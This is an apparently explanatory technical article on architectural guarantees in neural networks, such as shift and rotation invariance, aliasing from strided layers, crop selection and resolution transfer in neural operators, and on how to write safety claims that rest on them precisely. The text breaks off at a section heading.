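# Architectural Guarantees in Neural Networks: How They Fail and How to Verify Safety Claims That Rest on Them

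## What an architectural guarantee is and where it can break

An architectural guarantee is a property that a neural network has because of how its layers work, whatever weights it learns in training. The best-known example concerns the position of objects in images. A convolutional neural network, the design that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of an image, and many engineers concluded that it would give the same answer wherever an object appeared. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, gave one of these networks, InceptionResNetV2, a photograph and then the same photograph shifted by one pixel. The network's score for the correct class fell abruptly, though a person would not notice the shift. Under some of their test procedures, a one-pixel change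 altered the top prediction for nearly 30 percent of images.

Guarantees of this kind appeal to anyone who has to argue that a system is safe. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, while a property of the design, if it really holds, covers every input and survives retraining because it doesn't depend on the weights. Designers make similar claims about things other than position, for instance that one user's request has no effect on the answer another user gets. The one-pixel case is uncomfortable because nothing had gone wrong in the ordinary sense. Azulay and Weiss used standard networks with their published weights, and the design of those networks never had the property that people attributed to it.

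### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant to a transformation g if f(g·x) = f(x), meaning that transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. The list 3, 1, 2 sums to 6 in any order, so summing is invariant to reordering. Doubling every entry gives 6, 2, 4, and reordering the list before doubling gives the same result as reordering it afterwards, so doubling is equivariant. A program that labels a picture "cat" or "dog" should be invariant to shifts, while one that draws an outline around the cat should be equivariant, because the outline should move with the cat.

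The operation on the output can differ from the one on the input. Cohen and Welling (2016) extended convolutional networks from shifts to rotations and reflections in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. They write the condition as Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x), where T acts on the input and T′ acts on the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. The separation of user requests fits the same definition. If g replaces everyone else's requests with different ones, the first user's answer should be invariant to g.

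### Convolution, pooling and attention

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting array of sums, a feature map, shows where the picture resembles the filter. Write f(y) for the pixel at position y and ψ for the filter; the output at position x is then Σ f(y) ψ(y − x), summed over all y. Now shift the picture by t, so that position y holds the pixel that used to be at y − t. The derivation in Cohen and Welling needs one substitution, y + t for y:

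Σ f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y + t − x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − (x − t))

The right-hand side is the old output at position x − t, so the new feature map is the old one shifted by t. No step depends on the values in ψ, so the result holds for any filter, trained or random. It does require a grid with no edges, because the sum runs over all positions, whereas computers store feature maps in finite arrays. Cohen and Welling treat feature maps as functions on an infinite grid to simplify the analysis, and they claim equivariance for a stack of layers "at least up to edge-effects". The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) likewise notes that how a designer handles the ends of a finite signal affects how equivariant the layer is near them.

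A pooling layer condenses a feature map. Local pooling replaces each small neighbourhood, often 2 × 2 values, with its maximum or average. Global pooling averages the whole map into one number. Because an average does not depend on the positions of the values, this turns an equivariant feature map into an invariant number. Local pooling usually uses a stride, so the layer keeps only some results, for example every second one, and discards the rest.

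Attention layers are the core of the transformer networks behind today's language models. An attention layer takes a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with all the keys, turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average all the values into that token's output. None of these steps uses the token's position. Let P be the matrix that reorders the tokens, A the table of attention weights and V the table of values. Reordering the input turns A into PAPᵀ and V into PV, so the output changes from AV to PAPᵀPV = PAV, which is the old output in the new order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this property, called equivariance to reordering, with a similar argument, again for every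 setting of the weight matrices.

### Why equivariance survives stacking, and how one layer ends it

Suppose that two layers f₁ and f₂ are both equivariant. Then

f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x))

and the same move extends the result to a third layer and on to any depth. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) carries this induction through a whole transformer: without a position signal, reordering the input tokens merely reorders the outputs. Functions that act on each value separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are equivariant to shifts and reorderings without further effort. An invariant pooling operation at the end then makes the whole network invariant, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes.

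Designers could introduce invariance earlier, because once one layer is invariant, everything after it is too, as *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) points out. But this loses information. If a layer records only that two eyes and a mouth are present somewhere, no later layer can recover their arrangement. Cohen and Welling measured the effect of a similar loss for rotation, using randomly rotated handwritten digits. A network that discarded orientation after every convolution misclassified 3.21 percent of the test digits, while one that kept orientation through the last convolution and only then pooled misclassified 2.28 percent. Good designs therefore tend to need equivariance to last through many layers before the final pooling turns it into invariance.

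An example with eight pixels shows how one unsuitable layer can break the guarantee. The pixels are 0 0 4 1 0 0 0 0, at positions 0 to 7, and the filter subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. The ReLU sets the negative differences to zero, which leaves a single 4 at position 2, and a global sum gives 4. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the 4 in the feature map moves to position 3 and the sum is still 4. Now insert a stride of two before the sum, so that only positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 remain. The original picture still gives 4, but the shifted one gives 0 because its 4 is at an odd position, which the stride drops. The other layers behave as before, but the composition argument requires moving g from the inside of each layer to the outside, and that step is not valid for the strided layer.

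With the stride, shift equivariance is no longer guaranteed for all weights, though particular networks may still have it (if every weight is zero, the output never changes). A weaker guarantee remains for a stride of two, where shifting the input by an even number of pixels still shifts the output by half that number. Small changes to attention can also remove a guarantee. In networks that generate text, a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention with such a mask is not equivariant to reordering. This is useful because word order matters, and designers often add explicit position signals as well. But an auditor who knew only the theorem for unmasked attention would wrongly conclude that the network is equivariant to reordering.

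Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that if an identifiable network is exactly equivariant from end to end, then some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant, under some transformation of the intermediate values. Such a network therefore cannot be equivariant merely because the errors of offending layers cancel. Identifiability means, roughly, that two weight settings that compute the same function may differ only by harmless rearrangements, such as a renumbering of the neurons. Mathematicians have established this for certain activation functions, including tanh, but have only partial results for deep ReLU networks. The paper also does not cover skip connections, the links that carry a layer's input past it in most modern designs. The theorem is good support for auditing layer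 by layer, but it does not cover many networks that an auditor is likely to meet.

### Built-in and learned properties

Training can produce behavior that looks much like an architectural guarantee. The usual method is data augmentation, which means showing the network shifted or rotated copies of each training picture with the same label. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun et al. (1998) noted that a fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel, could in principle learn to give shift-invariant outputs. But it would need a very large number of examples and would probably learn many near-copies of the same detector at different places. A convolutional network is designed to apply the same detector across the whole picture, so it doesn't have to learn these copies separately.

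A built-in property holds for all weights, all inputs and all transformations in the stated set, whereas a learned one holds only approximately, for a single set of weights, on inputs resembling the training data. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full from partial translation invariance. Their example of partial invariance is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on shifted copies of its examples. It treats shifted versions of the training patterns alike but may not do the same for a new pattern. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, caution that augmentation usually moves current networks towards equivariance without guaranteeing it. Earlier studies that they cite found that the part of the equivariance a network hasn't learned may cause errors on inputs further from the training distribution.

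Training a network to respect a symmetry can leave some error, as an experiment by Shahverdi and colleagues shows. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and for the second half of training added a penalty for failing to respect left-right mirroring. They then fed in random noise and its mirror image, and fitted the best linear map between the first layer's two responses. In a classifier with tanh units, the median mismatch was 7.7 percent of the size of the response. It was 48 percent for up-down flips, for which training had included no penalty, so training had a large effect but did not eliminate the mismatch.

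Learned equivariance may still be the better engineering choice. Schlesinger and colleagues cite recent work in which networks without built-in symmetry outperform those that have it when both use the same amount of compute. But learned equivariance is a different kind of evidence for a safety argument, and it supports claims only about what has been measured.

A quick way to check whether a property is built into the architecture is to test the network before training it. If the property holds exactly at random weights, it is probably built in, although testing a few random settings doesn't prove that it holds for all of them. A property that appears only after training is learned. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, replaced the ordinary stride with one that uses the image's content to choose which samples to keep. With untrained weights,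 their networks were perfectly consistent under shifts, provided that the images wrapped around at the edges.

### How the belief in built-in translation invariance arose

The belief goes back to the neocognitron, a pattern recogniser that Fukushima (1980) described in *Neocognitron*. Its S-cells detect features, and all the S-cells in one plane have the same input connections, shifted to match each cell's position, which amounts to convolution. A C-cell responds when at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood responds strongly, so it keeps responding if the feature moves a little. After three stages of S-cells and C-cells, a single C-cell in each plane covers the whole input. Fukushima's abstract describes the last layer's response as "not affected by the pattern's position at all", while the introduction uses the weaker phrase "little affected".

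The evidence came from computer simulations. In the main one, a network with a 16 × 16 input was trained on five digits, each presented 20 times, and then recognised them at other positions and in distorted shapes. The design already included downsampling, which later turned out to be a chief cause of the one-pixel failures. Each plane shrank from 16 × 16 cells in the first S-layer to 2 × 2 in the last.

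LeCun et al. used both ingredients in LeNet-5, a digit reader whose weights came from gradient-based training. In one passage they write that local connections, shared weights and subsampling together ensure "some degree of" shift invariance. In another they make a stronger claim, that shared weights alone make it "automatically obtained". They counted subsampling as a source of invariance because a coarser map records positions less precisely. That is true of the blurring that their subsampling layers performed, but not of the discarding of samples. Simoncelli and colleagues, quoted by Azulay and Weiss, had already warned in 1992 that nobody can literally expect translation invariance from convolution combined with subsampling, except for shifts by multiples of the subsampling factors. Even so, people simply took the property for granted for a long time, as Chaman and Dokmanić remarked in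 2020.

### From theorem to safety claim

Several steps connect a theorem about convolution to a claim such as "the camera system will recognise a pedestrian anywhere in the frame", and each can fail in a different way.

| Link | What has to be true | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The mathematics covers the transformations that occur in use | The proof concerns an infinite picture, exact numbers or a different set of transformations |
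| Layer design | Every layer of the actual network meets the theorem's conditions | Some layer discards samples, treats borders differently or depends on position |
| Trained weights | Where the design leaves a gap, the weights keep its effect small | Training widens the gap, or closes it only for familiar inputs |
| Program code | The computation matches the formulas | Rounding makes results depend on the order of operations |
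| Deployed service | Everything around the network preserves the property | Resizing, filler values or shared processing of requests changes the input or the computation |
| Safety claim | The property supports the conclusion that somebody draws from it | The conclusion needs more than the property provides |

Showing that one link holds is no evidence that the next one does. A correct proof does not show that the guarantee holds under rounding, and a clean test on a laptop does not show how the model will behave on a busy server. The trained weights are an unusual link because a true architectural guarantee holds whatever their values. They matter only if the layer design has a flaw, in which case they determine how often the flaw changes an answer.

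The last link can break even when all the others hold. A network that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly translation-invariant, so a safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) that relies on invariance also needs separate evidence that the answers are right. If the network recognises a certain pedestrian at one position, exact invariance extends that result to every other position in the stated set. Approximate invariance extends it only with an error that must be measured.

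## State exactly what the design guarantees

The claim "this network is translation-invariant" is too vague to check. It doesn't specify how far the picture moves or what fills the gap at its edge. It also doesn't specify whether the label or the whole list of scores must stay the same, or whether this must hold for every picture or only for most. Two engineers can interpret the claim differently and cite the same theorem, and one may rely on a property that the theorem doesn't cover.

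### The parts of a checkable statement

A complete statement has this form:

For every weight setting θ, every input x in X and every transformation g in G, d(f_θ(g·x), g·f_θ(x)) ≤ ε, provided that C holds.

G is the set of transformations, including their sizes and a rule for handling whatever enters or leaves the input. X is the set of inputs. f_θ is one named output of the network with weights θ, d measures the distance between two outputs, and ε is the tolerance, which is zero for an exact guarantee. For an invariance claim, applying a transformation g in G to an output leaves it unchanged. C is the set of conditions, such as exact arithmetic or a fixed image size.

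Small changes to these parts change the guarantee. The network with a stride of two in the eight-pixel example satisfies the statement if G contains only even shifts, but not if G contains all shifts. If the designer drops "every weight setting", the statement applies to only one trained model, and someone has to check it again after each retraining. Replacing "every input" with "at least 95 percent of inputs" makes the statement weaker but still checkable, as long as it specifies the population the percentage refers to.

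### Cyclic shifts and the shifts that a camera makes

Theorems about shift-invariant networks usually concern cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Chaman and Dokmanić needed shifts to be cyclic for their networks to be perfectly consistent. Cyclic shifts make proofs easier because they lose no information. When a camera turns slightly, however, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters.

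No useful classifier can be exactly invariant to these realistic shifts on all possible pictures. Suppose a classifier's answer never changed when one column left the picture and an arbitrary new one entered. Feeding in the columns of a dog picture one by one would then turn a 224-column cat picture into the dog picture in 224 steps, without changing the answer. The same argument applies to any two pictures, so the classifier would have to give every picture the same answer. A guarantee about realistic shifts must therefore be limited to certain pictures or allow some failures.

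Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how far protection against cyclic shifts carries over to realistic ones. They resized pictures to 256 × 256 pixels, gave the network a 224 × 224 crop, and then moved the crop by one or more pixels. They used 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, choosing only those whose main object stays inside every possible crop. One of the networks they tested was AFC (alias-free convnet), which is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by design.

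Shifman and Weiss defined the output in two ways. The first was the label. The second was the picture they retrieved when they used the network's internal description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. The table gives worst-case consistency, the percentage of pictures whose output no shift up to the stated size can change.

| Network | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Label, 9 pixels | Retrieved picture, 1 pixel | Retrieved picture, 9 pixels |
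|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network | 76.7 | 86.5 | 69.8 | 46.3 | 10.4 |
| DINOv2, a large model trained without labels | 84.1 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 62.4 | 26.9 |
| AFC | 74.9 | 97.3 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 55.0 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4 | 98.8 | 89.5 | 95.1 | 63.1 |
| Proven lower bound for crop selection | – | 91.0 | 42.3 | 91.0 | 42.3 |

The theorem about AFC was true, and AFC did better than the other unmodified networks. But a realistic one-pixel shift still changed which image a search returned for about one image in ten (11 percent in the abstract, 10.2 percent in the detailed results). It changed the label for only 2.7 percent. Instability is therefore a bigger problem for a team that uses the network for image search than for one that uses only its labels, even though the same theorem applies to both.

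### A weaker guarantee about the right property

Shifman and Weiss also proposed Robust Inference by Crop Selection. A fixed rule scores every k × k crop of the n × n picture, and the classifier receives only the crop with the highest score. The rule must pick the same patch of the scene before and after the shift, but it doesn't need to find the object. One version computes the score by multiplying the crop's pixels by a fixed set of random numbers and taking the remainder after a division.

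The bound comes from counting crops. Along each side of the picture, a crop can start at n − k + 1 positions. Now consider the picture together with all the versions of it shifted by up to Δ pixels in each direction. Between them they contain n − k + 1 + 2Δ positions per side, of which n − k + 1 − 2Δ appear in every version. If the highest-scoring crop of the whole collection lies in this shared part, every version contains it and no version contains a better one, so the classifier receives identical pixels each time. If the top score is equally likely to fall at any position, the probability of this is

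((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or 91.0 percent. With Δ = 9 it falls to 42.3 percent. The measured figures are higher because a classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops.

This holds for any classifier with any weights, so it is still an architectural guarantee, but it guarantees only that a certain share of pictures is safe. Someone with a single picture cannot tell whether it belongs to that share, because a crop that includes the strip about to enter the frame might score higher. The bound also depends on top scores falling evenly over the positions. Shifman and Weiss designed the random rule to behave that way, but did not prove that it does on real photographs. The version of DINOv2 in the table uses a different rule, which responds to blob-like regions, so the theorem does not strictly cover its good results,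 which are measurements.

The method lowers accuracy because the classifier receives less of each picture. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent. For cyclic shifts, the method gives an exact guarantee if crops may wrap around the edges. A shifted picture then contains exactly the same set of crops as the original, so the same crop always scores highest.

### Accepting any grid and being accurate on any grid

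Scientists describe flows of water, air or heat with partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's changes in space and time. Conventional programs solve these equations on a grid of points, and fine grids take a lot of computation. A neural operator is a network that learns from solved examples to predict a problem's solution from its description. For example, it might predict the water pressure at each point in the ground from how permeable the ground is at each point. Its weights do not depend on the number of grid points, so in principle a user can train it on a coarse grid and run it on a fine one. Researchers call this zero-shot super-resolution.

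The guarantee behind this idea is discretization invariance. *Neural Operator* (Kovachki, Li and colleagues, 2022) requires that the network accept any set of input points, give an output at any point, and converge as the input grid becomes finer. Let Ĝ_L be the network running on L grid points and G_θ the idealised network that sees the whole input function a. Convergence means that, for every weight setting θ, the largest difference between Ĝ_L(a) and G_θ(a) over a compact set of input functions shrinks to zero as L grows.

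The true solution of the equation does not appear in this definition. The network converges to its own ideal version, which may be wrong, and a network that outputs zero for every problem passes. Kovachki and colleagues split the total error accordingly:

total error ≤ (difference between Ĝ_L and G_θ) + (difference between G_θ and the true solution)

Discretization invariance controls only the first term, and only in the limit. Another theorem in the same paper shows that some weights make the second term small, but training is not guaranteed to find them.

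The optimistic claim is older than this definition. In *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) introduced the most widely used neural operator, which splits its input into waves of different frequencies and applies learned weights to the low ones. They wrote that it has "a consistent error at any resolution". For the error curves behind that statement, they tested each network at the same resolution they trained it on. To show transfer between grids, they trained a network on a turbulent flow using a 64 × 64 grid with 20 time steps, then ran it at 256 × 256 with 80.

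In an early counter-test reported in *Spectral Neural Operators*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2022) trained a Fourier neural operator to compute derivatives, then ran it on a grid twice as fine. The outputs on the two grids differed by about 25 percent on average. They traced the difference to aliasing, since the activation functions create frequencies that the coarse grid cannot represent. They also objected to the usual test because, if the functions contain no fine detail, a finer grid adds points but no information. Passing the test in that case isn't super-resolution in any strong sense.

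Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, tested the two changes separately on data from three standard equations. Errors rose both when they changed the number of grid points but kept the frequencies in the data fixed, and when they changed the frequencies but kept the grid fixed. When they changed both, the loss varied about twofold across test resolutions for the Burgers equation and tenfold for the Navier–Stokes equations. They concluded that these networks cannot predict accurately at resolutions other than the one they were trained on, and recommended training on a mixture of resolutions.

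Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, dispute that conclusion. They trace the stripes in the predictions to a software fault in the step that turns frequencies back into values, which occurred with some combinations of hardware and software. They also criticise the settings, including the number of frequencies retained on the coarsest grid. After correcting both, they trained on a 16 × 16 grid and got predictions at 128 × 128 without stripes, though some high-frequency errors remained. They add that Sakarvadia and colleagues knew of the fault and published their results unchanged. Anandkumar is also an author of the 2020 paper and so has an interest in defending it, but the fault is specific, and the stripes are no longer good evidence against the architecture.

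For an auditor, the two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Duruisseaux and colleagues accept that errors may increase on finer grids, and they too recommend training at several resolutions when a user needs accuracy at new ones. Neither position supports the claim that the architecture alone makes predictions accurate on every grid.

A theorem settles the general question. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, consider a simple family of problems in which the correct output at point y is

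s(y) · ∫ x v(x) dx

where v is the input function on the interval from 0 to 1 and s(y) is either +1 or −1. One example reveals every sign on the training grid, so a learner can be perfect there. It reveals nothing about the signs between those points. With both signs equally likely, the best guess at a new point is zero, and the squared error is then the square of the integral. If v is at least a everywhere, with a > 0, the integral is at least a/2. A test grid with m times as many points has a share 1 − 1/m of new ones, so for some choice of signs the average squared error is at least (a²/4)(1 − 1/m), whatever the network and however many examples it has seen.

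A Fourier neural operator that Subedi and Tewari trained on such a problem with 128 grid points had a relative error of 0.0066 at that resolution, 0.96 at 256 points and 1.23 at 512. Discretization invariance holds trivially in this theorem because the input functions are available in full, but it concerns only the input grid, so it doesn't rule out this failure on the output grid.

Real solutions are usually less erratic, and the paper also gives a condition under which transfer works. Suppose the true and predicted outputs w both satisfy |w(y₁) − w(y₂)| ≤ c|y₁ − y₂|^α, which limits how fast they can change between neighbouring points. Suppose also that the training and test grids are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, with N points in the training grid and a whole multiple of N in the test grid. The mean squared error on the test grid is then at most twice the error on the training grid plus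 8c²N^(−2α). This guarantee is checkable because it states a tolerance and conditions, but the user must know c and α for both the true solution and the trained network. Even spacing matters because new points that cluster around one badly predicted training point can make the average error far larger. Solutions with sudden jumps violate the condition. For a version of the Burgers equation that produces such jumps, the relative error rose from 0.058 at 128 points to 0.161 at 256 and 0.205 at 512.

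Other recent work also shows how much accuracy across resolutions depends on training. In one experiment in *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026), a network had an error of 0.68 percent at its training resolution of 669, 3.15 percent at 1,004 and 8.37 percent at 286. Masking part of the network's internal data during training made the errors much more even. Yet the stronger reading of the theorem persists. In *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator*, Poccianti and Fanelli (2026) call zero-shot super-resolution the "immediate consequence" of discretization invariance, but the limit they give in support is the network's convergence to its own ideal version.

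### Rotation without reflection

Atomic models are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from the atoms' positions. Turning a molecule doesn't change its energy, so designers often build in invariance to rotation. Many molecules, like hands, come in left and right forms that are mirror images of each other, and no rotation turns one form into the other. SO(3) is the set of rotations in three dimensions, and O(3) is the larger set that also includes reflections.

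A network can be exactly invariant to rotation and still assign different energies to a molecule and its mirror image, which physically have the same energy apart from a minute effect of the weak nuclear force. This can happen if the network uses V = a · (b × c), where a, b and c are the vectors from one atom to three neighbours. V is the volume of the box that the vectors span, with a sign for its handedness. If a matrix R transforms all three vectors, V becomes det(R) · V. The determinant is +1 for a rotation and −1 for a reflection, so a rotation leaves V unchanged and a reflection flips its sign.

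A network designed to respect rotations but not reflections may learn to treat mirror images alike, but its design does not guarantee this. Invariance to reflection is also not always the right requirement. Left- and right-handed forms of a molecule rotate polarised light in opposite directions, so a network that predicts this rotation should flip the sign of its output under reflection. "Respects the symmetries of space" is therefore too vague for a guarantee, which has to specify SO(3) (rotations only) or O(3) (rotations and reflections) and how each output should transform.

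### One claim written out

Suppose a camera on a mast turns slightly in the wind, and a classifier labels each picture "person" or "no person". The engineers add crop selection with the sizes used above and want to claim that the swaying does not affect the label, but what the design guarantees is narrower than that.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Transformations | Realistic shifts of up to one whole pixel, horizontally and vertically, in the 224 × 224 picture that reaches the crop selector |
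| Inputs | Pictures that this camera takes in normal operation |
| Output | The label, "person" or "no person" |
| Tolerance | None; the label must be identical |
| Share of inputs | At least 91 percent keep their label under every shift in the set |
| Weights | Any |
| Conditions | The top score is equally likely to fall at any crop position, and identical crops always receive identical labels |

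The claim does not cover larger movements. It also does not cover shifts of a fraction of a pixel, which Shifman and Weiss list as a limit of their method. This second limit matters more than it may seem to, because shrinking a picture can turn a whole-pixel shift into a fractional one. If the camera's sensor is 1,792 pixels wide and the software shrinks its pictures to 224, a sway of one sensor pixel becomes a shift of an eighth of a pixel. The claim also excludes tilt, zoom and changes of light, as well as a person walking past a still background, since only part of the picture moves in that case.

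The remaining 9 percent of pictures may not be a random sample. They could include many of the difficult scenes where a stable label matters most, and the bound doesn't show whether they do. The bound also doesn't cover a long recording, in which many small shifts add up to a large one.

A stable label can still be wrong. If the classifier is right on 82 percent of pictures and stable on 91 percent, it may be both right and stable on as few as 73 percent.

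## Check the layers that discard samples

Once the claim is written out, an auditor can check the network for layers that break it, starting with strided layers. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) splits every such layer into an ordinary convolution or pooling operation, which preserves shift equivariance, and a subsampling step, which breaks it. The damage depends on how much fine detail the signal still contains at that point, and a theorem from signal processing gives the limit.

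### The sampling theorem

If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second pixel gives either 1 1 1 1 or 0 0 0 0, depending on where the sampling starts. The alternating pattern disappears, and shifting the row by one pixel changes the result from all white to all black. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling rate appears as coarser structure that the original did not contain.

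The same thing happens with less regular patterns, because any signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Suppose a cosine wave has f cycles per pixel and a layer with stride s keeps the values at positions 0, s, 2s and so on. The n-th retained value is cos(2πfsn). Raising f by 1/s adds 2πn to the angle, a whole number of turns, so the retained values don't change. Because cosine is symmetric, the frequencies f and 1/s − f also give identical samples. With a stride of two, a wave of 3/8 cycles per pixel and a longer one of 1/8 cycles per pixel both yield 1, 0, −1, 0, and no later layer can recover which of them was in the picture.

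By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, this confusion cannot arise if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency, because the samples then determine the signal completely. A stride of s takes 1/s samples per pixel, so every wave in the signal must be longer than 2s pixels, or four pixels for a stride of two. At that stride, a wave of exactly four pixels is too short, since its samples are 1, −1, 1, −1 in one position and all zero after a shift of one pixel. Engineers therefore blur a signal before downsampling it, to weaken the short waves.

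### A spike, a blur and a clip

A minimal example is a row of zeros with a single 1 at position 2, which a shift moves to position 3. A layer keeps only the values at even positions, and a global sum then adds them. The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

| Steps before the sum | Spike at position 2 | Spike at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep even positions | 1 | 0 |
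| Blur, then keep even positions | 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| Blur, subtract 0.3, set negative values to zero, then keep even positions | 0.2 | 0 |

Blurring repairs the sum because it spreads the spike, so part of it reaches an even position wherever the spike is. Subtracting 0.3 and clipping at zero, as a ReLU with a learned offset does, breaks the sum again. Only the middle of the blurred bump exceeds 0.3, so clipping turns it back into a spike. Clipping before or after the sampling gives the same result because the clip acts on each value separately.

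If the layer added 0.3 instead of subtracting it, nothing would fall below zero and the two sums would agree. Whether they agree therefore depends on a number that the network learns, so the property is no longer architectural. A better blur doesn't solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a wider blur, and another with an ideal filter that removes every wave above the limit.

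They also prove that a layer after a stride of s is equivalent to a layer before it with its filters spread out by a factor of s. So a nonlinear layer can create detail too fine for the samples left by an earlier stride, even if the layer discards nothing itself. An auditor who checks only that a blur precedes each stride will miss this.

### Shiftability

Simoncelli and colleagues, whose 1992 warning went largely unheeded, also defined a weaker property that a layer with a stride can have. A feature map r is shiftable if one fixed weighting function B can rebuild its value at every position x from the values at the retained positions xᵢ:

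r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

By the sampling theorem, this holds if the feature map contains only waves longer than 2s pixels. Azulay and Weiss show that global pooling over the retained samples is then invariant to shifts. Add up both sides over all positions x:

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

K is the total of B over all positions, and it is the same for every i because moving B by whole pixels does not change its total. The left-hand side is the sum before the layer discards any samples, and shifting the picture does not change it. The sum of the retained samples therefore also stays the same, although the individual samples change.

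Shiftability is sufficient for this but not necessary. The blurred spike is not strictly shiftable, because the function B that rebuilds it at position 2 gives a peak of 1/4 at position 3, where the true value is 1/2. Its sum is still preserved because the blur removes the pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, which leaves equal totals on the even and odd positions. A layer with stride s that feeds straight into global pooling can therefore be checked directly by computing the pooled value for each of the s × s possible starting points of the sampling grid and comparing the results.

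### Multiples of the total stride

Without shiftability, exact invariance holds only for some shifts. Strides multiply, so five layers with a stride of two have a total stride of 32. A 32-pixel shift of the picture becomes a shift of 16 values after the first of these layers, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, so every layer keeps the same samples as it did for the unshifted picture. A 16-pixel shift is a shift of one value by the time it reaches the fifth layer, so that layer keeps different samples.

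For InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss put the total stride at 60. Exact invariance should then hold for one in 60 shifts along each axis, or one in 3,600 in two dimensions. A test that used only multiples of the total stride would give a perfect result without covering the other 3,599 of every 3,600 shifts.

### How often one pixel changes the answer

A broken guarantee may change few answers, so Azulay and Weiss measured how often answers changed. They tested VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 from the software library Keras, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. Each of the six networks classified 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs before and after a one-pixel change.

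They made that change in four ways. In the crop protocol, they cut a random square from the photograph and resized it to the network's input size, then moved the square one pixel diagonally and repeated the crop and resize. In the black-background protocol, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224 × 224 canvas and moved it by one pixel. A variant filled the rest of the canvas with colours continued from the photograph's edge. In the last protocol, they kept the photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101. They applied the same kind of change to every photograph and did not search for harmful changes as an attacker would.

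| Network | Changed top prediction, crop (%) | Changed top prediction, black background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5 | 11 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14 | 29 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8 | 19 |

The two versions of ResNet50 share a basic design, but under the crop protocol one version's predictions changed more than twice as often as the other's, so a figure measured on one published version can't replace measuring the version in use.

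Azulay and Weiss agree that a small photograph on a black canvas looks nothing like the training data, and they use this to explain their results. When the embedded picture was about 220 pixels wide, close to the networks' usual input size, shifting it by one pixel changed the prediction about 10 percent of the time. At 100 pixels wide, the rate was about 30 percent for the more modern networks. They also ranked ordinary crops by how closely they resembled training photographs. The most typical crops hardly ever changed label, but the least typical did nearly 30 percent of the time, even though the cropping procedure was the same as in training.

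Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, and the networks had learned to be stable on such pictures. Tests on the usual photographs therefore overstate how stable a network will be when a camera's images are badly framed.

The instability grows with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained a separate classifier on the output of each of many intermediate layers, then shifted the input by one pixel. Predictions from early layers changed in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and the rate rose in deeper layers. This is consistent with every stride and every nonlinear layer adding some instability. The experiment shows only roughly where the instability arises, but a later tool, the Lie derivative, attributes the error to individual layers.

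Networks retrained with a blur before downsampling did only slightly better. With small embedded pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15 percent of the time, and for atypical crops the rate reached 20 percent. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the nonlinear layers, as in the spike example, though they did not isolate that cause. Their clearest evidence that the stride itself contributes is a small CIFAR-10 network from which they removed all subsampling. It was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for pictures of a size not used in training, and about as accurate as its counterpart with subsampling (roughly 80 percent). Removing subsampling requires more computation, since every layer then works at full resolution.

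These networks are old, but the measurements of DINOv2 by Shifman and Weiss show that the problem did not end with them.

### Quarter turns and the width of the input

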